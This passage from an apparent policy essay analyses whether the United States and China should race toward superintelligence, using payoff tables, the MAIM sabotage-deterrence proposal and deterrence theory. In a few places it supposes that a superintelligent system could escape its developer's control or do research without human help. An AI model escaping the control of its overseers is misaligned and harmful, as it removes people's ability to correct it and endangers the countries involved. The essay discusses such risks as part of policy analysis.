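Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their payoffs to argue that countries are in such a game too. They start with the prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time.

| What one country gets | Case for racing | Mutual race is worse | Winning is worth less | Cooperation is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
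| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They first lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because they think advocates of racing underestimate its dangers, including the harm to safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Much of their work is also testing systems for dangerous behaviour, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a test goes badly.

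This change makes the race worse for both countries but doesn't change either one's best choice. Racing is still the dominant strategy, because a country gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against a rival that also races.

They then lower the payoff of winning alone from 4 to 3, because the loser might steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, and the winner might lose control of its own systems. Against a restrained rival, a country now gets 3 whether it races or not. Racing is no longer better in every case, so it is no longer strictly dominant.

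The two reductions weaken the case for racing but do not overturn it, because a tie is not a reason for restraint. Racing still gives 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races, and it gives the same payoff as restraint against one that does not. Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominant. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race.

Restraint becomes the better choice only with the last change, which raises the payoff when neither country races from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the increase by arguing that cooperation could reduce both the dangers of AI and the risk of war. A country then gets 5 by joining a restrained rival and 3 by racing against it. It still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing against a racing rival. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each country prefers mutual restraint and races only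 if it expects the other to race. If the payoffs measured the strength of each country's preferences and not just their order, a country should hold back whenever it thought its rival had a more than one-third chance of doing so.

So the argument depends heavily on the payoff of 5 for successful cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want inspections and penalties to make cooperation work, but they do not try to estimate how likely countries are to agree on them. If two countries held back for a while without any agreement, the payoff might be closer to the original 3.

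Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same dilemma by examining what advocates of racing believe. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states are fairly rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do, because a state without that understanding would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman take these assumptions as given and argue that, if they hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

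The most immediate danger is war. Superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it could overcome that country's ability to retaliate. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence, and might rationally attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. This risk could be avoided if the rival did not understand the stakes, but advocates of racing assume that it does, and a project of that size would be difficult to keep secret. The rival might also hold off if it expected to win the race itself, but then victory would be far from certain for either country.

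Winning would bring its own dangers. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew very quickly, which is when control would be hardest. Even if an American project kept its system under control, the few people in charge would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens, which could destroy the democracy the project was meant to protect.

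This reasoning works best against people who make the most dramatic claims about superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage has less reason to race, but also less reason to fear a desperate attack. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want security. An expansionist rival might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

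Even a security seeker needs some assurance that the other side is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide it, because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about controlling AI in general. They argue that military and civilian systems are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. If they are right, two governments could both want restraint and still race because neither could prove it had stopped.

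### How racing could create the rival it fears

In a trust dilemma, each country uses the other's behaviour to predict what the other will do next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may persuade its rival that racing is the only protection against domination. The rival may also conclude, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible.

The example with a shared cost of 30 shows how this could happen. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of American restraint at 80 per cent. That is above the two-thirds they need, so they hold back. After an American president promises to win whatever the consequences, they lower their estimate to 50 per cent and accelerate. Their aims and their view of the danger have not changed. But American officials would see that China was now racing, and could easily take this as proof that they had been right.

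Rendall and colleagues apply this argument to American talk about an AI race. They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but think it may feel forced to try if the idea of a race takes hold. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story that China is in such a race came almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier groups that had inside information, stood to gain from confrontation, and exaggerated foreign threats.

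In a race that began this way, the United States would risk losing, provoking a war and losing control of AI. On war, Rendall and colleagues are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also point out that AI is hard to measure, so both countries could enter a confrontation believing that they would win.

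Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could be self-fulfilling, but they do not show that this has already happened. The argument also works only if the rival's choice depends on what it expects the other country to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would race anyway, and a country that held back would get 0 instead of 2. Someone who thinks China faces a prisoner's dilemma can therefore reject the argument without calling China's leaders irrational or aggressive.

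Rendall and colleagues also recommend steps that require little trust. No country benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about making AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the RAND model, however, making AI safer could also make racing more attractive. If shared research cut the harm done by haste from 30 to 10, two countries that had been willing to hold back would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would get 50 from the race that followed, which is more than the 30 from a more dangerous race but less than the 60 from mutual restraint.

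### Who estimates the payoffs

The main disagreement is about whether winning alone is better for a country than a world in which neither country races. Rational rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma if it is, and in a trust dilemma if it is not. In a trust dilemma, they have some reason to reassure each other.

There is less disagreement about how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. In most of these models, the best response is to race too, but that would change if a second racer made a catastrophe much more likely. Abraham and colleagues assume for simplicity that a second racer adds no risk, and acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game. They set the cost at 30, and if a second racer added more than 20 to it, holding back would be better even against a racing rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this possibility open, since human extinction could be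 much worse than domination by a rival.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and experts disagree about the most important of them. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Governments must therefore act on estimates, which can differ even between two rational governments.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits in the same way. Suppose instead that one government puts the shared cost at 10 and the other puts it at 30. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows what the first believes, it expects a payoff of 30 from accelerating and only 10 from holding back, so it accelerates too. Both could also end up racing if each privately put the cost at 30 but believed the other put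 it at 10.

To predict whether China would stop, it may therefore be more useful to know how dangerous its leaders think advanced AI is than whether they are aggressive. If they race because they think the danger is small, convincing evidence of danger could change their minds. It would also help if they knew that American leaders had seen and believed the same evidence.

Much of the information behind American estimates comes from the companies that build AI, which profit from government support for a race. However, not all of their leaders exaggerate the case for speed. In September 2026, some of them appealed for a slowdown.

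## Deterring superintelligence projects instead of racing

A country that fears a rival's superintelligence project could try to finish first, trust the rival to stop, or threaten to sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a stable balance of power based on the threat of sabotage. Under this balance, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each power holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the bid before it succeeds.

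A superintelligence project would endanger a rival whether the country running it kept control of the system or lost it, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rival to interfere early. The rival's options escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and wider hostilities. Starting with covert sabotage gives the country running the project a chance to back down.

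The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM differs in that it threatens to stop a project before it can do harm, rather than to retaliate after an attack. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to last for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

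The proposal is both a prediction that rivals will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it and a recommendation that governments make these threats more orderly. Governments would tell each other which projects would provoke a response, allow inspections and build data centres away from cities. They would also avoid fortifying the data centres in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

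### What the scheme assumes about the rival

Supporters of MAIM agree with advocates of racing that superintelligence could bring a decisive strategic advantage and that promises alone are unreliable. They disagree about whether a rival would stop its project. MAIM allows for a rival that is expansionist and willing to cheat, but it depends on that rival being rational enough to give up a project it expects to lose or regret. A government that adopts MAIM must also leave its own projects open to sabotage, and so give up hope of outright victory.

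Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count MAIM as racing, since each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up. But the separation is incomplete, because the wider strategy also includes competitiveness and limits on the spread of advanced chips, as Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

For the threats to work, the rival has to meet five conditions:

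1. It sees the same danger in superintelligence.
2. It can observe how far other countries have got.
3. It believes that they would carry out their threats.
4. It values survival more than a chance of dominance.
5. It has one authority that can decide to stop.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates three probabilities for the case in which the United States leads the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had ASI. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

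These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how three steps can each be fairly likely and yet unlikely to all happen. The calculation may also undercount success, because if the threat were completely convincing, the United States might never start racing and China would have nothing to attack.

### Whether governments see the same danger

Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. China's spies could also follow American research closely and still misjudge what it would make possible. Mazarr, who works at RAND, doubts that there would be a single moment when superintelligence threatened either country with defeat. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, much earlier in some fields than in others, and often with years between a discovery and a usable product.

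Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as advocates of racing do, that a small lead could grow quickly in an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research without human help. They expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to this as American ones. Security agencies also spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. This makes it likely that both governments would have the means to act, but it is weaker evidence that their leaders would risk a war because of a forecast.

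Convincing those leaders could be dangerous. In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when a state might start a war over AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, they consider an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and lasting gains for whoever is first. MAIM depends on governments holding similar beliefs. A campaign to teach Beijing about the stakes could therefore make Beijing's threats more credible and war more likely.

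Burdette and Demelash still put the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. MAIM mainly concerns a country that is behind and strikes to avoid domination. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger comes from a country that has just won the race and wants to keep others from catching up. This is also a problem for advocates of racing, because winning could create a new reason for war.

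### Whether they can observe each other's progress

The uncertainty that worries Kreps is also a problem for MAIM, because a government can count a rival's chips but cannot see improvements in its algorithms. Jason Ross Arnold develops this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). His main example is DeepSeek's reasoning model. The company spent much less than American laboratories, partly because of better algorithms, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had been surprised.

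Arnold gives other reasons for doubt. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign intelligence services understood it. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on the most advanced models, often at several sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder for foreign agents to infiltrate. A spy who can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it, so each side has reason to catch the other's spies even though the balance depends on them.

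Mistakes in either direction could be dangerous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and order an attack. They might also fail to notice a new design until it was too late. A government that fears the second mistake more will be inclined to attack on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, may want to attack even sooner.

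Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say the pursuit of superintelligence creates this risk with or without MAIM. They also think observers would have time to react, because most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Inspections could fill some of the gaps in visibility.

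But even if MAIM did not create the problem, it still needs a solution, because a threat deters nobody if the country making it cannot tell when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the proposal is circular, because governments would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. MIRI suggests that a country might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI to get around this, which it describes as apparently unprecedented.

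Secrecy is also where the scheme conflicts most directly with the usual case for an American lead. Aschenbrenner and others want laboratories to protect their models from Chinese theft. Under MAIM, weak security has advantages, because it lets rivals watch a project and interfere without using missiles. Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, one defender of the scheme even counts stealing a model as sabotage, since it narrows the gap. However, a laboratory that is open to Chinese spies may also be open to criminals and terrorists.

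Even if states could observe each other's projects perfectly, they would need to agree on what should trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a recursion as the red line. MIRI objects that this line comes very late and that laboratories could approach it gradually, with AI doing slightly more of the research each month. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is limited because a cyberattack that blacked out a country would be obvious to everyone, while outsiders may never notice when a laboratory's researchers stop making the important decisions. MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

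### Whether they believe the threat

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller think the threat is not credible. They argue that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Smaller attacks carry their own risks. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to accept American domination rather than take that risk, and American leaders might expect them to.

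Attacks that stay below this level may only cause delay. MIRI points to Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If a training run fails, developers can return to an earlier saved version of the model. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other and both kept going, although MIRI acknowledges the sample is small.

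Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would have to spend money and time protecting its facilities that it could have spent on research. If it ignored repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions and give others grounds for stronger measures. Delaney adds that small attacks can make later threats more believable, so China would not have to go straight from verbal warnings to missile strikes.

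These replies make a good case that sabotage would slow a project down, which could be valuable in itself because it gives safety researchers time. But the scheme would probably have to rely on the upper part of the ladder to make a determined government abandon the project. MIRI describes this as a move from denial, which makes the forbidden act fail, to punishment, which does enough harm in return that the act isn't worthwhile even if it succeeds. Punishment is more likely to cause escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly write that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, leaving ballistic attack as the only threat, the situation would be dangerously unstable.

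### Whether leaders would back down

MAIM requires the country that is behind to prefer a risk of war to domination, and the country in front to prefer slower AI to a risk of war. A government that puts its own survival first could make either choice. But MIRI warns that leaders who believe superintelligence means either permanent security or permanent defeat may take risks they would normally refuse. Delaney suggests that militarists in Washington might win the argument by calling any compromise weak.

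MIRI also sees reason for more confidence in deterrence, because it requires leaders to take consequences into account but not to be perfectly rational. A cautious government may not want to spend a fortune on a project that rivals will probably ruin. Delaney thinks that most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining supremacy. A Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier to win support for a compromise. The American president could even present the slowdown as a response to safety concerns at home. But Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while continuing its own.

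A threat against Washington also achieves little unless Washington is able and willing to halt several competing companies. Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker and considers this somewhat accurate for China. In the United States, however, private companies make many of the key decisions. Delaney expects Washington to take more control once Chinese attacks begin, but MIRI thinks officials might stay passive for fear that any interference would cost the country its chance of winning. Beijing might also mistake one company's decision for a national bid for dominance.

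### Whether coming second means subjugation

MAIM and the argument for racing both assume that a country without superintelligence could be at the mercy of a country that has it. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by either. Before 1945, a country that small would have needed a powerful ally.

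Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue can win even if it is weaker. A state whose economy was transformed by AGI would therefore still not be able to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

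AGI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and develop new ways to deliver its weapons. Even a superintelligent adviser would struggle to tell a leader how likely such a plan was to succeed.

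Hendrycks and Khoja are less confident. They think a country with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, mainly because it could invent and deploy new weapons faster than others could respond. Fearon answers that if people may imagine any capability at all, no defence will ever look sufficient. In that case racing would not make sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. This weakens the most extreme case for racing, but it does not settle how well real nuclear forces would deter a country with superintelligence. That depends partly on whether governments adapt those forces in time, and Fearon warns that the effort could itself start a dangerous arms race.

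Fearon's argument also allows for serious losses. AGI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. It could make biological weapons easier for terrorists to build and help small groups spread distrust. Countries without nuclear weapons would still depend on promises from countries that have them. These are reasons to stay competitive and prepare defences. They give much less support to the claim that the United States must accept a higher risk of catastrophe to avoid subjugation, since it would still have its nuclear arsenal if it came second.

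The same reasoning weakens MAIM. If China could survive as a nuclear power after losing the race, it would have less reason to risk war to prevent an American victory. China could still attack because of a mistaken belief, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, since leaders act on what they expect a technology to do. Fear of an AI system that nobody controls could also still motivate sabotage. Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger.

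Some of MAIM's critics at RAND would rather reduce the usefulness of an attack than threaten one. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps up in AI development and hides, disperses and protects its facilities. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends greater resilience, without an attempt to win the race or slow it.

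Protecting AI projects could also cause alarm, however. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's fortifying its projects and refusing inspections as evidence of belligerent intentions, and Chinese officials could interpret American fortifications the same way. Mazarr would offer them public assurances and more openness about American policy, but he concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem.

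## Whether an irrational or expansionist rival makes racing wiser

Whether a rival is irrational, unpredictable, expansionist or dishonest affects how it responds to threats, to offers and to falling behind. Some of those responses would make a race more dangerous, so evidence of these traits is not enough by itself to show that racing is the right policy.

### The deterrence condition

The political scientist Robert Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that one actor deters another by convincing it that the expected punishment for an action outweighs the expected gain. The expected punishment is the harm the second actor thinks it would suffer, multiplied by how likely it thinks that harm is. Only the second actor's estimates count, so a severe and sincere threat will fail if that actor doesn't believe it.

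Suppose a government has agreed to limit its AI development, and its leader is considering a secret crash programme. In this example, which uses invented numbers, success would be worth 100 to the leader, who sees a 30 per cent chance of it, so the expected gain is 30. The leader would lose 80 if other countries carried out their threats of sanctions and sabotage, and sees a 50 per cent chance that they will, so the expected loss is 40. Breaking the limit has an expected value of −10 and keeping to it has a value of 0, so the leader keeps to it.

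The table shows what happens when the leader's beliefs, risk tolerance or aims change.

| The leader | Expected gain | Expected cost, as the leader weighs it | Value of holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 40 | 0 | Holds back |
| Sees only a 25 per cent chance of punishment | 30 | 20 | 0 | Acts |
| Likes to gamble and gives losses half their weight | 30 | 20 | 0 | Acts |
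| Values success at 150 | 45 | 40 | 0 | Acts |
| Values success at 150, but the penalty rises to 100 | 45 | 50 | 0 | Holds back |
| Expects to lose 20 by holding back | 30 | 40 | −20 | Acts |
| Ignores costs | 30 | 0 | 0 | Acts |

Deterring a leader who doubts the threat takes better evidence that others will carry it out, enough to raise the leader's estimate of that chance above 37.5 per cent. Deterring a more ambitious leader takes a larger penalty, which may be more than anyone can impose. Jervis writes that American officials in the 1960s worked hard to convince North Vietnam that the United States would fight a long and punishing war, but overlooked the possibility that North Vietnam would rather fight such a war than give up reunification.

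A leader who expects to lose by holding back is easy to misjudge. Jervis argues that defenders usually think a challenger is tempted by gains, when the challenger often fears that its position will collapse unless it acts. Japan's leaders feared this in 1941, and China's did in 1950, when American troops were advancing through North Korea. American officials had no plan to threaten China and thought this was obvious. In the example, a penalty above 100 would deter the fearful leader, but so would an offer that reduced what the leader expected to lose by keeping the limit.

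Fear of loss may also make a leader more willing to take risks. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* reworks three standard deterrence games using prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to make a gain. If that is right, a government that is cautious while it is keeping up in AI could become reckless once it falls behind.

### A rival that ignores costs

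The last row of the table describes an undeterrable leader, on whom no penalty works. If China's leaders were like this, an agreement enforced by threats would fail, and so would mutual assured AI malfunction. But winning a race would also be very dangerous. A government that ignores penalties has no reason to stand by while its rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. It could attack data centres, invade Taiwan or use nuclear weapons. Advocates of racing are therefore inconsistent if they say that no threat would restrain Beijing but expect it to accept defeat.

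One kind of irrationality would make both beliefs consistent. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out that people can be irrational in many ways. They may have inconsistent values, calculate badly or fail to take in messages, and a government may act inconsistently because the people who run it want different things. A government divided in this way might be unable to agree either to stop its AI programme or to launch an attack. It would then not respond to threats, but it would be fairly safe to defeat. The claim that China's government is divided in this way is much more specific than the claim that China is irrational, and it needs its own evidence. It also implies that China is a weaker competitor, since a state that cannot coordinate its decisions will struggle to coordinate chips, electricity and research.

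The American nuclear strategist Keith Payne argued in *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2001) that US planners had assumed a generic opponent who was rational and also reasonable by American standards. But a leader can reason well from unfamiliar values or false beliefs and still do something that American officials consider unthinkable. Payne therefore wanted planners to study each opponent's beliefs and tolerance for risk, and to build defences in case deterrence failed. His argument gives reason to doubt both that threats will work and that an opponent will react sensibly to losing a race.

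John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato use a different test of rationality in *How States Think* (2023). They call a policy rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from genuine debate among the people in charge. By this test they judge Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union rational, although both ended in ruin. A rational state can therefore be extremely dangerous. The test also clarifies the USCC's worry that hardly anyone can talk Xi out of a mistake, since a leader whom nobody dares to contradict fails the requirement for debate. Such a leader may still be deterred by fear of punishment.

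One objection is that the test excludes too little. Mearsheimer and Rosato accept theories that contradict each other, so two governments could face the same situation, choose opposite policies and both count as rational. They can answer that world politics is uncertain enough to allow several sensible choices. But even if Washington knew that Beijing passed their test, it still wouldn't know whether Beijing would stop, cheat or attack.

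### An unpredictable rival

The faster a country moves, the less it has to fear from a rival whose progress it cannot forecast. Suppose a rival is equally likely to reach AGI at any point between 12 and 36 months from now. A country that expects to get there in 24 months has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If it gets there in 18 months instead, its chance rises to 75 per cent.

Whether hurrying makes the country safer also depends on how likely a rival's victory is to end in disaster and how much hurrying raises the risk from the country's own system. Suppose a rival's victory would have a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and the country's own system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing one if it takes 24 months to build. The total danger is then 12.5 per cent. If hurrying raises the risk from the country's own system to 10 per cent, the total is still 12.5 per cent. But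 if a rival's victory would have a 60 per cent chance of ending in disaster, hurrying cuts the total from 32.5 to 22.5 per cent. The case for speed therefore depends mostly on a belief about what the rival would do with its victory, and the rival's unpredictability alone isn't enough to support that belief.

A margin of safety is useful in more situations than speed is. Spare power stations, well-protected networks and time to check an alarm help whether the rival's behaviour leads to an attack, an accident or a misunderstanding. They would also help if the rival turned out to be harmless, in which case the extra risk taken for speed would have brought no benefit.

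People also tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with what suits them. Jervis writes that before the Second World War, British officials overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, after extrapolating from a few raids on London in the First World War. Three groups had reasons not to check the estimates. The air force needed bombing to be decisive because its independence depended on it, supporters of appeasement used the estimates to argue that war would be too destructive, and opponents of appeasement used them to argue for rearmament.

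### Leaders who seem mad

Some leaders are unpredictable on purpose. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling illustrates why this might help with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who carries explosives and keeps one hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up with them. Schelling says the chemist benefits from this belief whether or not he would really do it.

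In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each gets 4 for going straight while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 2 for swerving alone and 1 for a crash. A driver who is sure that the other cannot swerve should swerve, since 2 is better than 1. A driver who appears unable to swerve therefore wins, provided the other is rational and paying attention. Frank Zagare points out in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that theorists who explain the long nuclear peace this way have to assume that leaders are rational when someone threatens them but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction themselves.

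Schelling did not recommend that Washington rely on appearing irrational. A government that has to appear responsible cannot keep up a reputation for impulsiveness, and threats do not work on someone who cannot hear, understand or control himself. If both sides tried to look mad, each would be relying on the other to be sane.

The statistical evidence mostly suggests that a reputation for madness hurts leaders more than it helps them. McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and compared them with records of military threats and clashes. In the corrected results, leaders with a strong reputation for madness were more likely than others to become targets. Governments were also more likely to resist a challenger with such a reputation once a dispute had begun. However, a slight reputation for madness helped challengers with less than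 about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military power. A few notorious leaders strongly influence these results. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that affect the deterrence analysis most.

McManus suggests that a supposed madman's threats may be easier to believe but his promises of peace harder to believe, so opponents see little point in giving way. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work*, add that a madman's signals can be unclear. In 1969 President Nixon put some American nuclear forces on higher alert to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. Soviet officials noticed but could not tell what the alert meant, and some evidence suggests that they connected it with their border conflict with China. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, is more favourable to the tactic. In five survey experiments, perceived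 madness gave leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but did them considerable harm at home.

These findings concern reputations, and a leader with a reputation for madness may still be rational. In McManus's main results, leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than others to respond to a military challenge in kind, although the result reverses or disappears in some alternative tests. A Chinese leader's alarming speeches would therefore be weak evidence that deterrence cannot work. An American promise to win the AI race no matter what might convince Beijing that Washington means it, but it might also make any American promise of restraint harder to believe.

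### An expansionist that calculates

Deterrence works well against an expansionist rival, because a leader who wants more territory or power usually wants to keep what the country already has. Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt argued in 2003 that deterrence could contain even Saddam Hussein. Schelling requires only that the two sides share some interest, such as avoiding a disaster for both, even if they are enemies in everything else.

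It is hard to tell an expansionist state from a frightened one. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of how wars begin. In the deterrence model, an aggressor doubts that its opponents will fight, takes their concessions for weakness and demands more. The usual example is Hitler in the 1930s. In the spiral model, war grows out of a security dilemma. Each state arms only for defence and assumes its rival knows this, so it sees no innocent reason for the rival to arm. Many accounts of the First World War follow this pattern.

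According to a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, governments in both models adopt a policy because they wrongly believe it will make the other side comply. That policy is conciliation in the deterrence model and pressure in the spiral model. An American drive for superiority in AI could therefore restrain an expansionist China or push a fearful China to race faster.

Charles Glaser, in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that the right military policy depends on the adversary's motives. He distinguishes greedy states, his term for expansionists, from security seekers, but a state can be both greedy and insecure. An opponent's weakness may tempt such a state to expand, while a threatening military build-up gives it another reason to do so. The better policy is to defend what matters in ways that do little to threaten that state's security. In AI, protecting a power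 grid against hacking fits this policy much better than announcing a plan for dominance.

Motives can stay uncertain for decades. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis wrote that historians still could not be sure whether Britain had judged German intentions correctly before 1914. He also observed that when another state does something unwelcome, officials usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than the situation it faced.

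Scholars disagree about how reliable deterrence is, even against calculating opponents. Several books in the 1980s used detailed histories of crises to argue that deterrence theory had failed. Achen and Snidal, in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989), answered that such case studies could not show this, because a crisis happens only after a challenger has decided to take some risk, and when deterrence works well there may be no crisis to study.

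Lebow and Stein, in *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989), replied that rational deterrence theory starts from unrealistic assumptions. It generally assumes that challengers are rational, eager to gamble for gains, free of domestic pressure and able to tell whether they are challenging or defending. They found that such gamblers are fairly rare, and that leaders sometimes calculate as the theory expects but still behave differently.

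Fearon (2002) explains part of the dispute by looking at who chooses to start a crisis. A challenger that moves against something the defender obviously values has already allowed for a strong response, so a further threat is believable but unlikely to change its mind. Threats made during crises can therefore fail often even if deterrence prevents many other crises from starting. This weakens the historical case against deterring an expansionist China, but years without a crisis don't prove that deterrence works, since a rival may never have wanted to attack. If Lebow and Stein are right about what usually motivates challengers, threats should also come with a way for Beijing to accept a limit without a humiliating loss.

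### A rival that cheats

A rival that cheats for profit is responding to incentives, so verification is the natural remedy to test. Suppose the rival gains 50 from secretly breaking an AI agreement if nobody notices and loses 150 if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above 25 per cent, so an inspection system could miss most violations and still deter the rival.

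Advocates of racing can answer that the prize in AI may be far greater. If an undetected violation were worth 1,350, inspectors would need a better than 90 per cent chance of catching it. They would also have to catch it before it produced a decisive advantage, because nobody could impose the penalty afterwards. The other countries could reduce the prize for cheating by keeping their own researchers and computing power ready to resume work. If inspectors still could not catch violations reliably and early enough, a rival's dishonesty would be a good reason to reject the treaty, though whether to race without one would still depend on the risks of racing.

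### Defence that works whatever the rival thinks

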